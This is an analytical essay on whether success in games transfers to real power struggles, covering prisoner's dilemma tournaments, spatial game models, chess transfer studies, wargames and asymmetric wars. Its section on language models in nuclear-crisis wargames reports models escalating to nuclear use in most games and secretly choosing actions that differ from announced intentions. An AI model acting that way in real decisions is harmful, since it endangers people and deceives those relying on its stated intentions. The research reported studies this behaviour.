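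Axelrod's advice has held up better than tit for tat. He recommended being nice, returning both cooperation and defection, not envying the opponent's score and not being too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues found that being nice still helps when there are no random errors or when games are long, and that retaliation still matters, but that the winning strategies were often clever and somewhat envious.

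In theory, no strategy can remain the most successful forever. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that for every equilibrium of the repeated game, some sequence of new strategies would break it up.

In the 2004 tournament, competitors could submit more than one program. A team from Southampton University entered 60 that could recognise each other and work together to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top three places. Critics complained that this went against the spirit of the game, because the two prisoners aren't supposed to communicate. But real rivals usually can, so in this respect Southampton's entries were arguably closer to a real power struggle than Axelrod's original tournament was.

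### When players make mistakes

Tit for tat works poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can make them both defect every time, which gives them one point each per round. In an endless match with occasional random mistakes, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves at random.

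Some strategies cope better with mistakes. Generous tit for tat sometimes forgives a defection, which can end the cycle of retaliation. In the tournaments by Glynatsi and colleagues where up to 10% of moves went wrong, a strategy designed for such conditions came first at least half the time. In tournaments without mistakes, it typically finished about 7% of the way down the table. Strategies trained with mistakes also tended to do well in more types of tournament than those trained without them.

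Researchers who vary a rule also have to decide how far to vary it. Glynatsi and Knight first ranked strategies across tournaments with error rates from 0% to 100%, where an error means that a player does the opposite of what they intended. The top strategies ranked so high because of tournaments with error rates above 50%. When Glynatsi and Knight looked only at rates below 50%, all 15 of the top strategies changed. The second ranking is more useful, because no government does the opposite of what it intends most of the time.

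### When the game is likely to end

Whether cooperation pays also depends on how long the players expect to keep meeting. Suppose the game ends with probability q after each round, so it lasts 1/q rounds on average. Your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you expect 3/q points. If you always defect, you get 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/q in total. Cooperation is better when

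3/q > 4 + 1/q, which means q < 1/2.

At q = 10%, you would expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At q = 75%, you would expect 4 from cooperating and 5.3 from defecting.

This calculation covers only one kind of opponent. In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, which had randomly chosen entrants, strategies that mostly defect were already dominant when the chance of a match ending reached about 10%. Many opponents were easy to exploit or would have defected anyway, so the promise of future cooperation was worth less.

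Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested how language models respond to the same rule. Six of the seven tournaments started with 24 players, two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. The models knew the chance of the game ending and gave a short reason for every move. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average could gain copies for the next phase while the others lost them. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

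| Chance of ending after each round | How often Gemini cooperated | How often GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

When the game was likely to end at once, Gemini almost always defected, which was the best choice according to the calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, in one case because this "could foster trust", and died out by the third phase. Tit for tat died out too. The only survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. Since the survivors nearly always defected against each other, they must have earned about one point per round, a third of what a group of cooperators would have earned. Gemini therefore took over the population but scored poorly along with everyone else in it. Real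 power struggles can also leave the winner and everyone else poor.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the difference between two and three copies at 10% means very little. The collapse at 75% is much more convincing because it was so large and theory predicts it. All the models were fairly small, and newer ones may play differently.

One of their other findings probably depends on a rounding rule. At 25%, the number of copies of each strategy never changed, and Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this length of game is a "sweet spot" for a stable population. But they calculated each new number of copies by multiplying the old number by the square of the strategy's score relative to the average, then rounding to a whole number. A strategy with two copies would therefore keep two if it scored anywhere from about 13% below average to 12% above. With 2,400 players instead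 of 24, the same scores could have produced visible changes.

### The dispute about updating

In these tournaments, everybody plays everybody else. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May instead placed players on a grid where they played only their neighbours. Each cell contained a player who always cooperated or always defected. After every round, the player with the highest score in a neighbourhood took over the cell in the middle. Cooperators survived even though nobody could retaliate, because those in clusters benefited from each other.

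All the cells on this grid updated at the same moment. When Huberman and Glance (1993) updated them one at a time in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, cooperation vanished. They warned that a digital simulation can behave quite differently from the system it is supposed to represent.

A small example shows how the order can matter. Two cooperators get one point each, a defector gets b = 1.9 points from a cooperator, and all other scores are zero. Every cell plays its eight neighbours and itself. A straight border separates an area of only cooperators from an area of only defectors.

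- A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 5.7. A cooperator at the border scores 6, from itself, the two cooperators beside it and the three behind it.
- If all cells change at once, every defector at the border copies the cooperators, since 6 is more than 5.7. The whole border moves forward by one row.
- If only one defector changes, the new cooperator has a defector on each side. Those two defectors now have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.6, while the best cooperator nearby scores 7. When the new cooperator's turn comes again, it goes back to defecting.

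With b at 1.5, the two defectors would score only 6. The new cooperator would survive, its neighbours would join it, and the border would move forward under either rule. In this example, the order of updating therefore changes the outcome only when defection is very profitable.

Nowak and May, now with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied to the criticism by varying the rule themselves. Their 1994 paper, *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, reported that cooperation survives over a range of conditions. Another of their papers, *More Spatial Games*, varied the timing, the role of chance and the shape of the grid. It also found that a strategy can die out despite having the higher average score, because the outcome on a grid also depends on who each player's neighbours are.

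Later researchers extended the comparison to other games. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to clear it but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. EvoLudo, a website with simulations of such games, gives an example in which about 30% of choices are cooperative when players mix freely and about 10% when they play on a grid and all update their strategies at once. If they update one at a time, the grid increases cooperation instead. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage and the lower claim earns a bonus. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* reports very similar results for this game whether players update all at once or one at a time.

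This is a good way to deal with the objection that a result depends on arbitrary rules. Huberman and Glance changed a suspicious rule and showed that the result disappeared in their test. Nowak and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which the result held. Their claim was narrower than the original, but people can now check whether it applies to the case they care about.

Models that update every player at once suit populations in which one generation replaces another, such as annual plants, while models that update one player at a time suit populations with overlapping generations. Governments and firms don't all change their policies at the same time, so the results for one-at-a-time updating seem more relevant to power struggles.

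### Simulated states and universal empires

Political scientists have built models that are closer to international politics than Nowak and May's grid, whose cells could not make alliances or decide when to fight. In the models by Bremer and Mihalka (1977) and Cusack and Stoll (1990), for example, states on a map form alliances, decide whether to go to war, and absorb the states they defeat.

One question for such models is whether a balance of power can last. According to balance-of-power theory, states join forces against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. A 1995 survey by Duffy and Tucker, quoted in Engle's *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008), found that zero-sum games about international affairs tend "to produce universal empires". Engle considers this evidence against the theory and compares the games' outcome with the empires of Rome, China, the Incas and Britain.

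A simulation's rules can produce a universal empire by themselves. If defeated states disappear for good and no new ones can form, the number of states can fall but never rise. As long as wars continue and each has some chance of eliminating a state, a single state will eventually be left. Likewise, in the gambler's ruin, one player ends up with everything even if both are equally good. An empire at the end of such a simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether alliances work. How long the balance lasted, or whether alliances could stop the wars altogether, would be more informative.

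Engle's own proposed model uses a different rule, under which a state that has lost everything continues to exist. Engle chose this rule because real states rarely disappear completely, and mentions that Poland has often been dismembered and then restored. In this model, three states trade, arm, pay tribute or attack each other, and one can dominate the others for a while but can't eliminate them. The historical examples fit this version at least as well, since none of those empires ruled the whole world, and Rome and the Incas eventually lost everything they had conquered.

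Some models of rival states also have the opposite problem to Nowak and May's grid. They run conflicts one after another, although real wars often overlap. The political scientist Gavan Duffy studied this assumption in 1992, and it could change a model's outcome. Suppose state A has a strength of 10 and its neighbours B and C have 6 each. The stronger side wins every war and absorbs the loser's strength. If A fights one war at a time, it defeats B by 10 to 6, grows to 16 and then defeats C, which creates an empire. If A has to fight both at once and divides its army equally, it loses both wars by 5 to 6, which leaves two equally strong states.

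Overlapping wars can also help the strongest state. If B and C are allies, together they can defeat A by 12 to 10. But if a fourth state attacks C at the same time, C may have no troops to spare, and A can conquer B. Making wars happen one at a time can therefore make an empire more or less likely, depending on the alliances. To find out which, a modeller would have to run the model both with and without overlapping wars.

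## Has success or behaviour in games predicted anything outside them?

To test transfer directly, researchers have to compare what people or programs do in a game with what they do outside it. Rerunning a simulated war under new rules doesn't do this, because the result is still a simulation.

### Chess and other abilities

Psychologists speak of far transfer when practice in one activity improves performance in a very different one, for example when chess lessons raise a child's marks in mathematics. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) pooled 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* On average, children who took chess lessons did about 0.34 standard deviations better than children who didn't, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

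However, most of these studies compared chess with ordinary school lessons, and children may try harder because they are doing something new. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, whose members take up a different new activity. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reported that better-designed studies found smaller effects, and that studies with an active control group found little or no effect. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools, reported in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (2018). A year after the lessons ended, the children who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the others.

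People who expect a chess champion to do well in a power struggle are making a different claim, that good chess players already tend to be good at other things. This is partly true. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If both abilities are normally distributed, the better chess player in a random pair will also be the better reasoner about 58% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance.

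The evidence is mixed on whether chess players use their foresight even in other games. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Someone who reasons backwards from the last turn will conclude that the first player should take the money at once, but most people pass. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players took it at once, including every grandmaster, but Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found that chess players almost never did.

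Many of the players in the second study were good at another game that tested only looking ahead, so they had that skill. They may have passed because they expected their opponents to pass too, which makes passing profitable. A skill can therefore carry over to a new game without producing the behaviour that theory predicts.

### Language models trained on simple games

Researchers can control exactly what a language model practises. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) against themselves. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model.

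| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 percentage points from self-play. The other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4, likely because the games mostly taught the base models to work through a problem before answering, which the others could already do. When a model trained against an opponent that moved at random instead of itself, its performance collapsed. Training against a fixed opponent stopped helping once the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

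Liu and colleagues also looked for habits that the models might have carried over from games to mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so it helps to go through the options one by one. Late in training, the models went through cases this way in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, probably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Another language model classified the games and solutions, so the percentages are approximate.

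The results for new games are harder to interpret, because how useful the training looks can depend on the opponent. In Pig, players decide whether to keep rolling a die or bank their points. A model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its Pig games against models trained on the other two games, while the model trained only on negotiation won 1.1%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that poker teaches a model to reason about probabilities. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the negotiation model won 98.6% of its games and the poker model won 98.8%.

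These experiments are much better evidence for far transfer than the chess studies, at least for models with little previous training. However, the eight tests are exams, with no opponents and no resources to fight over. A model that improves at mathematics might also get better at planning a campaign, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Do people behave the same way outside the laboratory?

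Economists have argued for years about whether people who share money or keep promises in a laboratory game also do so in ordinary life. Steven Levitt and John List (2007) listed reasons for doubt in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* Participants know a researcher is watching, usually play for small sums, and have volunteered. The researcher also limits their choices, and people who can only give money or keep it may give more than people who can also take some.

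List's own study of sports-card dealers is their best-known example. In a game similar to a laboratory experiment, dealers gave better cards to buyers who made generous offers. In the actual market, dealers who didn't expect to meet the buyer again were much less likely to reward generous offers this way. The dealers' apparent gratitude in the game may therefore have been concern about their reputation in the market.

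In *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015), Colin Camerer replied that experiments are meant to reveal general principles and don't have to imitate one particular setting. He also reviewed studies that closely matched a laboratory game to a real situation, and found no replicated case in which the main result failed to carry over. This is encouraging, but there were few such studies, and researchers can match a game only to a setting they already understand well.

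In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's behaviour in games with their behaviour outside them. Participants played standard games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. They later faced seemingly ordinary requests, such as helping to carry boxes or giving to charity, and reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games explained very little of their responses to the requests or their reported past behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed earlier studies, in which the average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field was about 0.14, so the games accounted for only about 2% of the differences in people's field behaviour.

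Camerer could still be right about average effects even if behaviour in games poorly predicts how individuals behave elsewhere. Suppose people cooperate more when others can punish them, both in the laboratory and in a fishing village. Researchers could discover this effect in a game even if the most cooperative player was one of the greediest people in the village.

Behaviour in a game sometimes predicts behaviour outside it when the two situations are very similar. In Dean Karlan's *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (2005), borrowers in Peru played a game in which one person sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Those who returned more were more likely to repay their loans later. Both decisions are about whether to pay back someone who trusted you, so it makes sense that one predicts the other. It is harder to think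 of a laboratory game that resembles a decision to start a war or seize a government, which is one reason armies use wargames.

### What makes a wargame different

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the participants' decisions affect what happens next. Serious wargames often recruit officers, officials or other experts, and give them a detailed situation to respond to. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified games by how much freedom the players and the umpires have:

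| | Umpires follow fixed rules | Umpires use their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from set moves** | Chess, Go, Diplomacy without conversation | Early free Kriegsspiel |
| **Players can propose or say anything** | Diplomacy with conversation | Seminar and matrix games |

Kriegsspiel was a nineteenth-century Prussian game for training officers. The original had strict rules, while the later "free" version let an experienced officer decide what happened. In a modern matrix game, a player proposes an action, such as bribing a provincial governor, and argues why it would work. Other players can object before the umpire decides.

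Open moves address one weakness of board games by letting players do things the designer never considered. But when a human umpire decides what happens next, the umpire's beliefs can shape the result. If an umpire believes that economic sanctions usually fail, they will probably fail in the game, and that outcome shows only what the umpire thinks about sanctions.

Wargames for teaching also usually have strict rules and timetables, and can become so abstract that they lose touch with reality, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that it isn't always clear who paid for a wargame, which makes the findings harder to trust.

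People who run wargames often claim less for them than outsiders assume. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, say that some games are for teaching and others for answering a question, but they see both mainly as a way to study human judgement under pressure. The most useful result may be that a team ignored an intelligence report or became more aggressive after talking among themselves, because the organisers can ask the players about it afterwards. On this view, how the players reached their decisions matters much more than who won.

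Even these observations may not transfer. League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action. Someone who has travelled to a two-day wargame is unlikely to spend it waiting, while a real government can often let a crisis fade.

### The record of wargames as forecasts

The best-known success is the series of games about a war with Japan that the US Naval War College ran between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that officers had played this war in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks near the end surprised them. Historians also say planners learned from the games that a fleet rushing straight across the Pacific would arrive weakened and far from its bases. The navy later planned a slower advance from island to island.

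Nimitz's remark is weaker evidence of forecasting than it sounds, because if officers play a war in hundreds of different ways, some of the games will resemble whatever happens. To judge the games as forecasts, we would need to know which outcomes they made look likely in advance and how often those outcomes failed to occur. The attack on Pearl Harbor still caught the fleet unprepared, so officers can play through a possibility without expecting it. The lesson about distance and bases is more convincing because it came up repeatedly and had a clear cause that also existed in the real ocean.

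Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million, is the best-known contested case. Micah Zenko (2015) describes it in *Millennium Challenge: The Real Story of a Corrupted Military Exercise and Its Legacy*. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side, Blue, couldn't intercept them. Then he launched a sudden attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

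The organisers put the fleet back and continued. They also restricted what Red could do, for example by making it reveal some of its air defences, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Blue eventually won. The organisers argued that thousands of people still had to practise the rest of the exercise. That is a reasonable justification for a training event, but Blue's victory under these conditions is no evidence of who would have won a war. The military later acknowledged in its own report that the organisers had restricted Red so much that the ending was effectively scripted.

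Red's attack is more informative than Blue's victory because it showed that, at least in the simulation, an imaginative opponent could find a weakness in the plan. It did not show how often the attack would work, since the two sides fought that battle only once. Such limited testing is typical of the field. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed did not run enough comparison games or properly measure statistical uncertainty.

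### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models make wargames easy to repeat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

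At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and some coverage has confused the two results. The figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats.

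The ranking of the models changed when a game had a deadline. These are their wins and losses, leaving out the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would still be split at least this unevenly about one time in 16. The change in its behaviour is clearer, as its highest level of escalation in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

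Payne sees strong parallels with his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and GPT-5.2 was restrained, like OpenAI's older models, when it had plenty of time. But it became far more aggressive as a deadline approached, whereas GPT-4o mini had kept cooperating even when a match was likely to end soon. The models are from different generations, so this isn't a fair test of either, but it shows that it is risky to predict how a developer's next model will behave from how an older one played a simpler game.

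### Do the models or the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules may explain some of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with a large enough lead won immediately. Using nuclear weapons damaged both armies, but a side that conceded while the other pressed on would have lost territory. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn this.

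League and Dawson ran a small test in which models could propose any action and set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The two sides avoided war, and did so again when one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs. The first two versions differed from Payne's games in both the goals and the freedom to propose any action, so League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

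Panda and Reddie offer another explanation. Language models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because they want to deter their enemies, while their doubts usually stay private. Learning from this material may well make the models more aggressive, but that can't explain on its own why changing one side's instructions made such a difference.

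The models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running the games a thousand times would have made this result look very reliable without making it a better forecast.

A simpler experiment by Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, makes it easier to see what each rule does. In every period, two models each choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after any attack. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, changing one feature at a time:

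| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Players can send messages | 42.5% |

These directions match well-known theories of international relations. But a third player raises the risk of war even if nobody becomes more afraid, because there is one more player who might attack. Nearly all the two-player wars began at once. If each player independently attacks with probability a, a war rate of 65% means 1 − (1 − a)² = 0.65, so a is about 41%. With three such players, the war rate would be 1 − (1 − a)³, or about 79%, which is close to what Chupilkin found. The estimate is rough because some models attacked far more readily than others. Fear may also explain part of the increase.

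The models' training data probably also included the theories that these games are supposed to test. A standard argument is that players should defect in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate for a while anyway. The models went to war in every game with a known end, and many produced this argument to explain their attacks. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to states.

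### Comparing models with experts

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same wargame to language models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president after Chinese militia boats approached an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the second half, a new AI weapon had accidentally killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

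For each of the 21 actions, the researchers tested whether a model chose it about as often as the human experts did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on 10 and 9. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The models seem better at reproducing which factors matter to human players than how often players choose a particular action. Neither the accuracy of the AI weapon nor the training of its crew significantly changed what the human teams did, but China's attitude did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training.

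The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. Lamparth and colleagues describe their tone as "farcical harmony", and telling a model that the players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use a model to represent a particular foreign leader.

*Playing the Adversary* (2026), a paper from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), describes a game about an Arctic crisis. An AI system, using a model of Russian priorities and institutions, played Russia against human players from NATO countries. NSI concluded that the AI could put sustained pressure on the human players. That makes it a useful training partner, but doesn't show that it behaves as Russia would.

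### Why reality seldom tests a forecast

Even the comparison with experts only shows whether models play a wargame like humans. Testing whether models or experts behave as a government would requires real crises of the same kind, which are rare. Panda and Reddie point out that there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare the games with.

Suppose a wargame suggests that a certain type of crisis has a 20% chance of ending in war, while the true chance is 5%. Five crises in a row then end peacefully. This would happen 33% of the time if the wargame were right and 77% of the time if the true chance were 5%, so it is only weak evidence against the game. It would take 18 peaceful crises in a row to favour the lower figure by 20 to one. At one crisis per decade, that is 180 years, by which time weapons and governments would be very different.

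Extreme forecasts are easier to reject. If nuclear powers used nuclear weapons in 95% of crises, the chance of two crises both ending without nuclear use would be 1 in 400. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan both ended without it. Payne's scenarios were more desperate than many real crises, and Payne recognises that luck may have helped real crises end without nuclear use. Even so, 95% can't be a good estimate of how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons in crises like these.

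None of this evidence shows how large an effect would be in real power struggles. The training studies show that transfer is possible and, for language models with little previous training, the direction of practice's effect. They are weak evidence for ranking contestants, since the poker model's huge lead over the negotiation model at Pig almost disappeared against a different opponent. Laboratory games that closely match the real setting can support claims about the direction of an effect, but correlations of around 0.14 are far too low to rank individuals by how trustworthy they will be.

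Wargames mostly support claims that something could happen. This can be enough for planners, because a navy can improve its defences against small boats without knowing how likely such an attack is. A wargame supports a claim about which way a factor changes the outcome only if that factor also exists outside the game, as the distances in the Pacific do. Instructions and deadlines seem to change how far language models escalate, but the evidence comes from few games. Applying this finding to governments would require evidence that they respond in the same way.

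## Do real conflicts show the pattern that the games suggest?

Nuclear crises are too rare to test a forecast against, but states have fought hundreds of ordinary wars, many of them between very unequal sides. These wars can show whether skill makes up for a lack of resources in war, as it does in handicap chess.

### How often the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied almost 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger than the other. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them.

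He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's product, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. The United States had roughly ten times as many of each, so its product was about 100 times as large, or about 50 times after halving.

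This method overstates the gaps. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent already reaches 5 to 1, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. It also counts soldiers who never took part. The United States kept much of its army out of Vietnam, whereas a chess player starts with every piece on the board.

The definition of victory also favours the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the 30% is the share of wars that the stronger side failed to win. Since the stronger side was usually the attacker, the weaker side could often win just by making it give up. North Vietnam, for example, forced the Americans to withdraw but gained no control over the United States. Most of these victories are therefore poor evidence that a weak party could take over a strong one.

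### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft thinks the result of a war between unequal sides depends mainly on whether they choose the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, for instance by defeating its army. An indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do this by avoiding battle, prolonging an occupation and adding to the occupier's losses, while strong states do it by attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. If both sides choose the same kind of strategy, the weaker side can't offset the stronger side's advantage, and the stronger side should win quickly. If they choose different kinds, the war drags on until people in the stronger state want to end it.

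In Vietnam, the Americans nearly always won pitched battles. North Vietnam's leaders noticed this and put more effort into the guerrilla war in the South, where American firepower killed many civilians and turned other civilians against the United States. The weaker side had found a kind of war that suited it better, but a chess player who starts without a queen can't switch to a different kind of game.

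The stronger side won 76% of all the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. The weaker side won 63% of the wars in which they used different kinds, and those wars lasted longer (4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7).

An older explanation, by Andrew Mack, is that the weaker side cares more because its survival is at stake. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often treat a distant war as vital too. He adds that Mack's theory can't explain why weaker sides have won more often over time against equally superior opponents. But his own theory explains only a small part of this change:

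| Period | Wars with different kinds of strategy | Weaker side's expected win rate | Weaker side's actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 26% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 28% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 30% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 22.2% | 33% | 51.2% |

The expected rate assumes that weaker sides always won 24% of wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and 63% of the others. It rises by less than seven points, while the actual rate rises by 39. The actual rates come from the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book. The book covers a slightly different set of wars, but that can't account for such a large gap. Something besides strategy must have changed, perhaps the spread of nationalism or of modern small arms, two of the rival explanations Arreguín-Toft discusses.

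The 63% is also uncertain. Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply that the two sides used different kinds of strategy in only about 22 of 170 wars, so the true rate could be from roughly 40% to 80%. About 35 of the weaker sides' 50 or so victories came in the other wars, where his theory predicts that the weaker side will lose.

Some of his labels also depended on how the fighting went. He classified a bombing campaign as barbarism if it kept killing civilians after evidence that it wasn't working. A failing campaign was therefore more likely to be put in the category that his theory expects to fail against a direct defence. Guerrillas also need places to hide and support from civilians, and these could have helped them under any strategy.

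### Measures of national power

Population and army size are crude measures of strength. Political scientists more often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that any such measure is hard to construct because power has many dimensions. To compare two states, researchers use the capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores. If state A has 6% of the world's capabilities and state B has 2%, A's ratio is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75.

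This ratio is a poor guide to A's chance of winning, unlike an expected score in chess. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well it predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which at least one state threatens or uses force. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data that predicted the outcomes about ten times better.

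So the data do contain useful information about who will win, but the simple ratio doesn't capture it. Even the new score may leave many outcomes unexplained, because ten times a tiny improvement over guessing can still be small. The score is also based on past disputes, so it may do worse in a new kind of conflict.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that the usual measures of power overlook how much a country with a huge population must spend to feed, police and govern its people. He prefers to measure net resources, meaning what remains after these costs, which he estimates by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. Suppose country A has ten times as many people as country B, but each produces a fifth as much. A's GDP is twice B's, but its GDP per person is only a fifth of B's, so on Beckley's measure A has 40% of B's power (2 ×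 0.2). *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes a similar measure called surplus domestic product, which subtracts the minimum cost of keeping the population alive from GDP.

Beckley's argument helps explain why China lost to much smaller powers in the nineteenth century. But an army can also waste its resources. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from Marine Corps University, says that neither GDP nor CINC reliably predicts the outcomes of particular wars. In the cases it examines, including the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Ukraine, the results also depended on how ready the armies were, how they fought and whether they could get their forces where they were needed.

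### How armies use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that the way an army uses its forces matters more than their number or their technology. Since the First World War, soldiers who cross open ground in large groups have been easy targets. A skilled army spreads out, uses cover, keeps the enemy under cover with artillery and machine guns while small units advance, and defends in depth with reserves behind the front line. In March 1918, German troops used such methods to break through British lines, although they had only a small overall advantage in numbers. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them after a few miles.

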